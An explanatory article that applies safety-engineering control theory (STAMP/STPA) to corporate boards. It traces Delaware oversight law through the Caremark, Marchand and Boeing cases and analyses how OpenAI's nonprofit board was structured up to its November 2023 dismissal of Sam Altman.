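# Corporate boards as safety controllers and the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

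## Boards of directors and the idea of a safety control loop

A board of directors holds final authority over a corporation, whether a business or a charity. Some companies that build advanced AI have given their board, or a body linked to it, an explicit role in keeping the technology within safe limits. The best-known attempt to use a board's authority over an AI developer came in November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days. Whether a board can hold an AI developer to safety limits depends partly on law and partly on money and personalities. Safety engineers have a fairly exact way to frame the question. They treat safety as a problem of control and ask whether whoever is in charge can see and do enough to keep a process within its limits.

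### What a board does

Management, rather than the board, runs a company from day to day. The chief executive and the other officers work there full time, give instructions to staff and know the business in detail. Many directors have other jobs and learn about the company mainly through meetings and papers. The two groups overlap, however, because a chief executive often sits on the board and so has a vote in the body that judges their own work.

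The law of the US state of Delaware governs OpenAI and many other large American companies. Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, unless the corporation's founding certificate divides the powers differently. Shareholders do not run the business, as the online textbook Open Casebook explains, but holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove a director, with or without cause. A charity generally has no shareholders, which is one reason OpenAI's nonprofit board is an unusual case.

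The board's most visible power is over the chief executive. *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's plain-language guide to its corporate law, lists hiring and firing executive officers among a board's ordinary business decisions, along with long-term plans and strategy. Boards also approve major transactions, some of which also need shareholders' consent.

Directors can also demand information. In a 2019 case about the pizza chain Papa John's, a Delaware court affirmed that directors have "virtually unfettered rights" to inspect their company's books and records, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records*. However, Law Journal Newsletters (2016) pointed out that even a director gets only "books and records", which is much less than a party to a full lawsuit can obtain. The right also helps only directors who suspect there is something to look for. Directors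 mostly rely on what officers bring them. Delaware law protects them when they do so in good faith, although it also expects them to read such material critically.

A board makes decisions collectively. Unless a company's own rules require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present carries a vote. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can decide. Acting without a meeting requires every director's written consent, so a chief executive with a seat on the board can block such an action but cannot alone block a vote at a meeting.

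### Accidents as failures of control

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out a systems view of accidents. She argued that many accidents cannot be explained as a chain of failures, in which a broken part or an operator's mistake sets off the next failure. No part broke on the Mars Polar Lander, for example, but when it unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced a false signal of touchdown. The software then shut down the engines, as it was designed to do after a landing, while the craft was still 40 metres up.

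Leveson's alternative, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), starts from safety constraints, which are limits on behaviour that must hold to prevent harm. For example, the lander's engines must stay on until it reaches the surface, and a ferry must not sail with its car-deck doors open. Harm follows when these constraints are not adequately enforced. Investigators then ask why, and the search tends to lead up the hierarchy to the people who design, schedule and supervise. For the *Challenger* space shuttle, it leads from a rubber seal to the managers who chose to launch although engineers had raised concerns about how the seals behaved in the cold.

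A home heating system shows the parts of a control loop. The room is the process under control. The thermostat is the controller, which issues commands to keep the room at a target temperature. The heater is the actuator, which carries out the commands. A sensor supplies feedback, or information about what the process is doing. The thermostat also holds a process model, here little more than the current temperature, the target and a rule about how heating affects a room. When the stored temperature is below the target, the thermostat turns the heater on. The sensor registers the rise and updates the stored temperature, and when that reaches the target, the thermostat turns the heater off.

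If someone puts a lamp next to a thermostat's sensor, the stored temperature rises, the heater stays off and the room gets cold, even though every component works. Leveson traces many accidents to this kind of mismatch between a controller's model and the actual state of what it controls.

Leveson takes from control theory four conditions that any controller must meet. It needs a goal, which in STAMP means the safety constraints it is responsible for enforcing. It must be able to act on the process. It must have a model of the process that is good enough to estimate the present state and the effect of an intervention. And it must be able to observe the process to keep the model up to date. Strength in one condition does not make up for the lack of another. For example, a thermostat with an excellent sensor cannot warm a room without a heater.

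The loop repeats at every level of an organisation, with each level setting limits for the one below. In Leveson's example, the manager of an oil refinery needs to know the state of the safety equipment and of the workforce's training. The head of the whole oil company has a much less detailed picture of any single refinery but needs a broader picture of all of them. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes the loop in ordinary management terms. Responsibility belongs to the controller, authority consists of the actions it can take, and accountability works at least partly through feedback. Leveson's general diagram runs from legislatures and regulators down through company management and has no separate box for the board, though adding one is a small step. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay on AI risk that borrows the title of Leveson's book, places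 company boards among the higher-level controllers, alongside governments and courts.

Misleading feedback and delay, two familiar problems in engineering, also affect boards. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, an indicator showed operators that a valve had moved when it had not, because it was wired to reflect the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. Directors are in a similar position if managers report that they have commissioned a safety review and the board takes this to mean that the product has passed one. Delay arises because commands take time to have an effect and feedback takes time to arrive, so a board that meets every three months may be relying on information that is three months old.

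Directors usually talk about their work in terms of strategy, risk and duty. Few would call themselves controllers or think of the power to sack someone as an actuator. The control loop is a way of analysing a board from the outside. Even safety can have a small place in the standard guidance for boards. A research report from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, noted that current principles for corporate governance have "relatively limited reference to safety".

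The analogy is also weak in places. Unlike a thermostat, which has one goal, directors weigh safety against revenue, speed and the corporation's other goals. They also get much of their feedback from the managers they are supposed to control, who, unlike a thermostat's sensor, have a stake in what they report. That dependence on managers seems to be a reason for drawing the loop, since a diagram makes it easy to see.

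### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

STAMP is a theory of how accidents happen, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the working method that goes with it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the method in four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent, the hazardous states that could lead to those losses, and the constraints that rule out those states. Second, they draw the control structure, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. Third, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Fourth, they look for why that might happen.

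A command can be unsafe in four ways, and Leveson and Thomas hold that the list is provably complete:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- The controller gives a command that leads to a hazard. This covers the right kind of command in the wrong amount.
- The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or out of order.
- The controller stops a command too soon or applies it for too long.

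Their running example is an aircraft's automatic brakes. The brakes are dangerous if they fail to come on after landing, come on during a normal take-off, come on too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Whether braking is necessary or hazardous depends on the context, so an analyst has to state the context every time.

The entry about duration applies only to commands that last, such as braking or holding back a product. It does not apply to dismissing a chief executive, which happens at a single moment. Reinstating the same person is a separate command with its own timing.

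Aviation, defence and car companies use STPA widely, but Leveson concedes that scientific comparisons with the chemical industry's standard technique, the hazard and operability study, are only beginning. In the best one so far, two expert teams analysed the design of a gas-removal system at a fertiliser plant, without knowing that the plant had later had a hydrogen fire. The team using the standard technique recommended 436 actions but missed the valve problem that contributed to the fire. The STPA team found the problem with less than half as many people and in less than half the time. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, described here by the method's inventor, and it tested the method on valves and automation rather than boards.

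Researchers have since applied STPA to AI. Simon Mylius, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), argued that the control structure should include an AI company's internal roles and processes as well as its software. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) used the method to map the governance of algorithms. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, observe that analysts have already applied the method to cases where one chief executive controls an organisation of thousands, a position similar to a board's. However, their own detailed work leaves out the layers of management, and they warn that no such technique is guaranteed to find every hazard. Support for using STPA on a board comes more from the generality of the theory than from trials.

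### An invented board

A hypothetical software company has seven directors, one of whom is the chief executive. It plans to release a new AI assistant on 1 June to replace the version customers use now. The safety constraint is that the company releases no product until its safety team has finished reviewing it. In late May, a director hears that the review is behind schedule. The command in this example is an order to hold the release.

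| Item | What it means | For the invented board |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The controller has a limit to enforce | The directors have agreed that no product goes out before its review is complete |
| Ability to act | The controller can change what the process does | The board can order a hold, and staff will carry it out |
| Model | The controller knows the current state and can estimate the effect of a command | The directors know how far the review has got and what a hold would set off |
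| Ability to observe | The controller receives information about the process | The safety team's findings reach the directors before 1 June |
| Command not given | Safety requires a command and none comes | The review is incomplete and the board orders no hold |
| Command wrongly given | The command itself leads to a hazard | The board holds a reviewed release that would have fixed a dangerous fault in the older version |
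| Command badly timed | The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The board orders the hold on 3 June, when customers already have the product |
| Command stopped too soon or applied too long | The command lasts for the wrong time | The board lifts the hold after two days with the review still incomplete, or keeps it for months after the review has ended and leaves customers with the faulty older version |

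The upper half of the table helps to explain the lower half. Suppose the chief executive tells the board on 25 May that the review is on track, and it is not. The directors still have their goal and their power to order a hold, but their model is wrong, so they do nothing. In STPA, the unsafe act is failing to order a hold while the review is incomplete. The directors' false belief is a cause of that act, and Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing the two. The distinction is useful in practice because the same failure could have other causes, such as an honest report that does not arrive until 2 June.

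Much also depends on what happens if the board does nothing. *Engineering a Safer World* contrasts active controls, where someone must detect a danger, diagnose it and respond before the loss occurs, with passive ones, such as the old railway signal whose arm dropped to "stop" if its cable broke. The invented board is an active control because the product goes out on 1 June unless the directors step in. If the company's rules required a board vote before every release, inaction would keep the product off the market. The directors could still vote the wrong way, and the rule would work only if managers followed it, but a late or misleading report would no longer let the release go ahead by default.

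A board may also give the right order and see it ignored or reversed. The handbook states that "a control structure does not assume obedience", and the last step of STPA covers safe commands that nobody carries out as well as unsafe ones. Suppose the directors vote on 28 May to hold the release, but engineers who have spent a year on the product threaten to leave and an investor threatens to withhold money. This is countervailing pressure, meaning force from employees, investors or partners who resist a controller's decision or try to reverse it. The board keeps its formal power to order the hold, but the pressure may make the hold impossible to maintain, in which case the command stops too soon.

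Resistance is sometimes justified. Leveson and Thomas point out that a pilot may disobey air traffic control when the safety of the flight requires it, and engineers may likewise know something that the directors do not. Whether or not the resistance is justified, the board's process model needs to cover what several hundred people are likely to do right after the vote, as well as the product and the review.

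## What the law asked of directors about safety before 2023

Since 1996, Delaware's courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and must then pay attention to it. Lawyers often call this duty of oversight the *Caremark* duty, after the case that began it. In terms of the control loop, the duty is mostly about feedback and has much less bearing on what directors decide once the information has reached them.

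### From Caremark to ice cream

The health-care company Caremark International paid about $250 million after federal investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the business. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, approved a settlement in which the company promised closer supervision and the directors paid nothing. Allen thought the directors had probably done enough, but wrote that a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight could make directors liable. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, quoted Allen's warning that such a claim was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

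The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit against its directors because the board had a working compliance programme. It also set the test that judges still use. Directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, they must have known they were not doing their job.

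The court treated such a failure as a breach of the duty of loyalty, which includes acting in good faith, rather than the duty of care. Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, so directors who are merely careless about safety will often owe no damages.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty of oversight to product safety. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015. The company recalled all its products and came close to bankruptcy, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying reports before the deaths, but nothing in the minutes showed that the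 directors were told about them.

A lower court dismissed the shareholders' suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it. The court reasoned that judges may infer bad faith when a board has "undertaken no efforts" to stay informed about an issue critical to the business, as quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). Food safety was clearly critical to Blue Bell, which sold only ice cream. The company had complied with some food regulations, but meeting these routine requirements did little to show what the board itself was monitoring. The ruling let the suit continue but did not find the directors liable. Other product-safety suits then survived attempts to dismiss them, and *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) includes the 737 MAX case among them.

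### Boeing's missing feedback

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors. The account below comes from the shareholders' complaint and from company documents. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn had to take the complaint's specific allegations as true at that stage of the case, and they were never tested at trial.

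Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, an existing aircraft with larger engines, in August 2011. Boeing wanted it quickly because Airbus had a fuel-efficient rival on sale. Three people at the meeting recalled no director asking how the new engines would affect safety. The board then left the rest of the programme to the chief executive, who did not have to come back for approval. The engines made the nose tend to pitch up, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed it down. The software relied on a single sensor of a type prone to false readings. In an internal analysis, Boeing found that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed that pilots would respond within four.

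None of the five standing committees on Boeing's board had responsibility for aircraft safety in its charter. The Audit Committee oversaw risk in general, but in practice it dealt with financial and production risks. From the 737 MAX's development to its grounding, the committee never mentioned safety in connection with the aircraft. Employees could take concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, but its members were mid-level managers who did not report to the directors. Several airlines, including Delta and Southwest, did have board safety committees.

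| When | What people at Boeing knew | What reached the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | A senior engineer at the 737 plant warned managers about safety and was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane" | Nothing |
| Early November 2018, after the first crash | The US aviation regulator estimated a fatal crash every two to three years if Boeing left MCAS as it was, and Boeing's own assessment agreed | A half-page email, a week after the crash, which expressed the belief that the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS |
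| Later in November | Boeing was already revising MCAS | Messages disputing press reports about MCAS, then an "optional" phone call for which there are no minutes |
| December 2018 | The revision was still unfinished | Five minutes, in a two-day meeting, on a legal memo that covered the crash among other things |
| February 2019 | The chief executive and the general counsel knew, around this time, of a Boeing pilot's message about having "unknowingly" lied to regulators | A legal update, after which the board put off any investigation |

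The board misunderstood the aircraft, and its main source of information was Dennis Muilenburg, who was both chief executive and chairman and had an obvious stake in what the directors believed. In November 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, and one director forwarded a summary to Muilenburg. He told the board that the article was "categorically false". Nothing in the record indicates that the directors pressed the point, although they could have ordered an investigation at any time.

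After the second crash and the grounding of the fleet, the board spent two and a quarter hours on the 737 MAX at its April 2019 meeting and examined MCAS critically for the first time. Muilenburg later said that Boeing would have grounded the aircraft after the first crash if it had known then what it knew afterwards.

In September 2021 Zurn let the claim against the directors go ahead on both branches of the *Stone* test: that the board had no system for monitoring safety, and that it had ignored the first crash as a warning. Boeing argued that directors had kept track of the regulator's certification of the aircraft, but Zurn replied that they had done so to monitor schedules and revenue. Some of the evidence that directors knew they were falling short came from a colleague's emails, which proposed a meeting devoted to quality and recalled another company where every board meeting began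 with product safety. The emails date from March 2019, after the second crash, so they are better evidence of what directors knew by then than of what they knew while Boeing was designing the aircraft.

The shareholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, more or less conceded this when the case settled. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), Friedlander thought it would have been very difficult to prove that directors had failed in bad faith before the first crash. The claim about the months between the crashes was stronger but covered a smaller share of the losses.

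Insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, the largest recovery of its kind in Delaware and a little over 1% of the more than $20 billion that the crashes and grounding had cost the company. The directors paid nothing and denied wrongdoing, and no court found them liable. Two shareholders objected and wanted the directors to contribute personally. Zurn called the wish for contrition understandable but approved the deal, partly because only insurance could provide a meaningful sum.

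Boeing also agreed to change how it was run. At least three directors would have expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, a senior safety officer would report to the full board at least twice a year, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board. Most of these terms were binding for at least four years. They are arguably the more useful part of the settlement, since they gave the board some of the feedback it had lacked. Shareholders got them by bargaining, and Zurn pointed out that a win at trial would not have produced them.

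### Why these suits are hard to win

The claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether a company sues. Shareholders who want to sue on its behalf must first show that a majority of the directors could not judge the claim impartially, usually because those directors would probably be liable themselves. They must show this with specific facts, before they can question any witnesses. In the first Boeing case, shareholders used their right to inspect company records to obtain more than 630,000 pages. Zurn inferred that if evidence of safety oversight was not in those pages, it did not exist. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advised boards to document their oversight in a form they can later produce. That is sensible advice, although a board could follow it without much improving its oversight.

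Shareholders must also show bad faith, and even gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness, is not enough. A second Boeing case shows how much this requirement protects a board that does receive reports. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts for a repair and nobody had put them back. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August 2026.

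By then Boeing's board was discussing safety at every meeting, and its new Aerospace Safety Committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports to the directors and argued that nearly all of them were red flags, meaning warnings so clear that ignoring them implies bad faith. Zurn answered that this would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. According to one report, a problem with workers wrongly certifying manufacturing steps had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn treated this as a known problem that managers were working on. The aircraft was still badly assembled, but this time the board had been trying to find out about such problems, as the duty required.

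Zurn also separated legal risk from business risk. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but how much danger to accept within the law is ordinarily a matter of business judgment. Zurn cited a 2022 decision, which observed that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. Ice cream and airliners are subject to detailed safety regulation, but in 2023 no US agency had to certify an AI model before its release. A Delaware judge might well have treated the dangers of a new model as business risk, however serious they were.

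The 2026 ruling applied the existing test without changing it. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) describes the ruling as confirming that bad faith is hard to plead even after a major event. Zurn cited a July 2025 decision about the drug company Corcept Therapeutics, which reached the same result because the complaint had not identified red flags that should have alerted directors to an illegal scheme.

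### What they cannot do

An oversight suit begins after the harm, so it cannot stop a release, though it may frighten other boards into paying attention. It compensates the company rather than the people who were hurt. Zurn acknowledged in 2021 that the primary victims were the dead and their families, and that it might seem "callous" to call Boeing and its shareholders victims too. The families had to seek compensation by other routes. If a product harmed only outsiders and made its maker richer, shareholders would have little or no loss to recover.

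These cases also do not set a level of acceptable risk. Zurn said that the failings listed in *Marchand* were not a checklist, and that directors have wide discretion over how they monitor the business. Delaware law does not require a safety committee. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposed amending corporate law to require one at AI startups. If a board receives a frank report that a product may be dangerous, discusses it in good faith and allows a release that breaks no law, the directors have probably met their duty of oversight.

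### Three kinds of director

Directors' legal duties on safety depend largely on the type of organisation they serve. The comparison below follows *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, which also argues that profit pressure can weaken special governance structures.

| | Whose interests directors must serve | Who can sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | The corporation and its shareholders | Shareholders, usually on the company's behalf |
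| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | A balance of shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit | Shareholders, but not the other people whose interests count in the balance |
| Charity | The charity's purpose | Typically only its directors and the state attorney general |

A PBC's directors have more freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but the form does little to make them do it. Delaware courts defer to how directors balance the two, as long as they decide with care and without a conflict of interest. The people who might be harmed cannot sue, and shareholders are unlikely to object when directors favor profit. *Amoral Drift* also reports that some scholars consider the form nearly redundant, since the same deference already protects most ordinary boards that take outsiders into account.

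A charity's directors owe their loyalty to a purpose rather than to shareholders. If that purpose is public benefit, they may be able to justify a decision that costs investors a great deal of money, and may even have a duty to make it. The duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty, so it presumably covers a charity's directors too, but it is hard to enforce. Shareholders brought all of the cases described above, and a charity has no shareholders. A director who disagrees with the others can sue them, but only while still on the board. Donors, employees and the public typically have no right to sue over these duties.

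The state attorney general is often the only outsider able to hold a charity's board to its purpose. An attorney general can act for the public without owning a share or proving a financial loss, and can negotiate terms as well as go to court. The attorneys general of Delaware and California later set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, while Elon Musk, an early donor, brought his own suit in *Musk v. Altman*. But an attorney general has many other charities to watch and doesn't attend board meetings, and so depends even more than a director does on what other people choose to report.

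## How OpenAI's nonprofit board was meant to control the company, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity. Its founding certificate, which it filed with California's attorney general in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), gave the charity's purpose as funding AI research, development and distribution for the public's benefit. OpenAI could not issue stock or pass its income to any private person. If it closed, its remaining assets had to go to another charity or to a government for public use.

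### A charity that chose its own directors

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists two directors at the founding, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. While they were planning the lab, Altman proposed in an email that five people should govern it. According to Fan and Nguyen, the five would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when this was not obvious. In another email to Musk, Altman suggested a separate safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, but the 2016 bylaws do not provide for one.

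The bylaws gave the directors wide powers. The chief executive worked "subject to control of the Board", and the board could dismiss any officer with or without cause. Each director could inspect the charity's records. The directors were also the charity's only "members", the group that elects and removes directors, so the board chose its own successors and no investor or donor could vote it out. The bylaws did less to ensure feedback, requiring only one board meeting a year.

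In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles that later became part of its contracts with investors. The Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

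This promise was probably the closest thing in the design to a safety constraint, but it was loose. OpenAI left the specifics to be worked out case by case, and someone would have had to judge that a rival was both close to AGI and suitably careful. OpenAI's newer principles, from April 2026, no longer include the promise (Euronews, 2026).

The duty to humanity is also hard to define. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the directors still owed the ordinary duties of a nonprofit's board, and asked what loyalty to the corporation means when its mission takes priority over profit. The duty to humanity did not specify how much risk was too much.

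### Capped profits

By 2019 OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff, and a charity cannot sell shares to raise that money. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investment but limited investors' returns to 100 times their investment in the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

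The figure of 100 became well known, but it applied only to that first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits" by then, and news reports in 2023 had it rising by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years. (OpenAI has since replaced capped stakes with ordinary stock, under the 2025 arrangement set out in OpenAI's *Our structure*.)

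A cap of this kind limits the largest returns but has little effect on investors' incentives before they reach it. An investor whose return is capped at ten times the stake still has a strong reason to want fast growth until then. The cap mattered more for who would own the proceeds of AGI than for how carefully OpenAI would release its next product.

The nonprofit controlled the for-profit business through OpenAI GP LLC, a company it wholly owned. Investors and employees were limited partners, who shared in the profits but had no right to manage the business. Most of the staff, about 100 people in 2019, moved to the for-profit business, and many now had a financial stake in it.

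### What Microsoft bought

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed roughly $13 billion by November 2023, much of it as cloud computing instead of cash. It became a minority owner of the operating company at the bottom of the chain. It was due up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered a set part of its investment, and it had its own profit cap.

Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and director, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main supplier of computing power. It kept its right of first refusal on that business until 2025, according to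 Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

Microsoft did not get a seat on the board. Fan and Nguyen call this a departure from standard practice, since lead investors in a start-up usually insist on seats and often hold enough votes together to replace the whole board. Microsoft became a non-voting observer only after the crisis. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a far smaller backer, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its founder, Holden Karnofsky, became a director.

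Microsoft's licence was also limited to "pre-AGI" technology, as the November 2023 article *Non-profit motives* explained. The board alone would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, so Microsoft was paying for rights whose limit the board would set.

Microsoft had money at stake in OpenAI but no vote on its board. Even so, OpenAI could not easily do without Microsoft's computers or its next payment.

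### Why the designers expected control to work

According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes OpenAI's later restructuring, the aim was to "harness market forces without allowing those forces to overwhelm its charitable purpose". The designers relied partly on the directors' duty to the mission and partly on limiting the directors' financial interests. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and only those without a stake could vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. Altman held no equity directly, though he had a small indirect interest through an investment fund. It is not obvious that the voting rule covered the dismissal of a chief executive, which could also cost investors money.

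Holding no equity in OpenAI is a narrow test of a director's independence. The day after Altman's dismissal, Loeber objected that one outside director, Adam D'Angelo, ran an AI chat platform that partly competed with OpenAI. Two others, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, sat on the advisory board of the same AI governance organisation, which Loeber thought made their votes too predictable. These complaints about the board's balance are reasonable, but they do not suggest that any of the three had a reason to favour OpenAI's investors, which was the danger the equity rule addressed.

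The investors' paperwork, like the employees', began with large purple boxes warning of the nonprofit's control. Everyone who signed agreed that the duty to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Fortune (2023) noted that investors had little recourse when the board acted against their wishes, because they had no say in choosing the directors.

A majority of directors could remove any director in writing, without a meeting or notice, so a chief executive with a seat on the board might not know about a removal in advance.

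All of these provisions concern the right to decide. An investor who has signed such a warning has probably given up most grounds for suing, but can still decline to invest again, and an employee can still resign. The design made the board hard to overrule but did much less to help it if the people below it refused to cooperate.

### From dismissal to a single release

The board had more actuators than the power to dismiss Altman, but most of the strong ones were crude.

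| Actuator | What it would do | How finely the board could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | Replace the person running the company | Strong, but all or nothing |
| Remove or appoint directors | Change who sits on the board | All or nothing for each person, with only an indirect effect on the company |
| Declare that OpenAI had reached AGI | Put later technology beyond Microsoft's licence | All or nothing, and unusable until the claim was credible |
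| Stop competing and help a safer rival | End OpenAI's own race to AGI | The most drastic of all, with no agreed procedure |
| Refuse a licence | Keep a particular technology from Microsoft | Fairly fine, but only before OpenAI had granted the licence |
| Review the chief executive's pay | Reward or penalise performance | Fine in amount, but probably weak |
| Set up a committee | Give a few directors the board's powers over a subject such as safety | As fine as its terms allowed, if managers kept it informed |
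| Give management an order | Hold or change a particular product | Very fine on paper, with no routine for using it |

Dismissing a chief executive is an all-or-nothing measure. It also affects safety only indirectly, since the board relies on the successor to run the company differently. A board that is worried about one product, or about how much managers are telling it, needs a less drastic measure.

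On paper, an ordinary majority vote of the board should have been enough to hold back a single model, because the bylaws put all of the charity's activities under the board's ultimate direction and the charity controlled the companies below it. However, there is no sign that releases routinely came to the board for approval. To stop a launch, directors would have had to hear about it in time, call a meeting and win a vote, and if they did nothing the product went out. In the earlier terms, they were an active control. A month after the crisis, OpenAI published a framework that allowed the board to reverse executives' safety decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). The announcement suggests that the board did not already have a working procedure for doing so.

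The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, reviewed releases. It was not a board of directors. Fan and Nguyen mention it as a joint board for reviewing the deployment of AI systems, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, describes an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Neither account mentions that the DSB had to report to the nonprofit's directors, although the directors could presumably overrule it under their general authority over the company.

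The DSB was a level below the directors and much closer to the product. If OpenAI put every model through it, an unfinished review would keep a model off the market without the directors having to act. They could count on this only if somebody told them when a model had skipped the review, and whether that had happened was later disputed. Under this arrangement, Microsoft, which had no seat on the nonprofit board, took part in reviewing individual releases, while the outside directors, who were supposed to have the final say, apparently did not.

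### Four votes out of six

By the end of 2021 the board had nine members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The six members from outside the company were D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner, the investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd.

Three of the outsiders left in 2023. Hoffman went in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments, Zilis in March without a public explanation, and Hurd in July to run for president. The board replaced none of them. Removing a director required the votes of more than half of all the directors, which was five on a board of eight or nine and four on a board of six or seven.

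| Period | Directors | Votes needed to remove one | Directors from outside OpenAI | Could the outsiders do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 to January 2023 | 9 | 5 | 6 | Yes, with one to spare |
| After Hoffman left | 8 | 5 | 5 | Yes, if all agreed |
| After Zilis left | 7 | 4 | 4 | Yes, if all agreed |
| After Hurd left, July 2023 | 6 | 4 | 3 | No |

Until Hurd left in July 2023, therefore, the outside directors could have removed Altman without help from anyone who worked for him. Afterwards they needed the vote of one of the three insiders. Altman was hardly going to vote for his own removal, and Brockman, who resigned in protest on the day it happened, was very unlikely to, which left Sutskever. Removal took four votes, so any of the three remaining outside directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, could also have stopped it by refusing. Those three and Sutskever signed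 the document dismissing Altman on 16 November 2023, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

Loeber suggested that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. But one more vote would not have prevented it, because if Hurd had stayed and sided with Altman, the four directors who voted for the dismissal would still have been a majority of seven. Stopping them would have taken two more opponents. Loeber may still be right that a larger board would have reached a different decision through discussion.

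A board of six can also split evenly, and this one had no shareholders to break a tie. The directors could not agree on whom to appoint to the empty seats. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), thought both sides understood that whoever gained a majority could appoint further directors and keep it. In Gwern's account, Altman could have gained a majority by removing Toner. Fortune (2024) reports that Toner later accused him of trying to push her off the board that autumn. Removing her would also have taken four votes, those of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and either D'Angelo or McCauley. The three insiders would then have had a majority on the remaining board of five. Gwern's reasoning works only if Sutskever sided with Altman, so Sutskever's vote was decisive for both sides.

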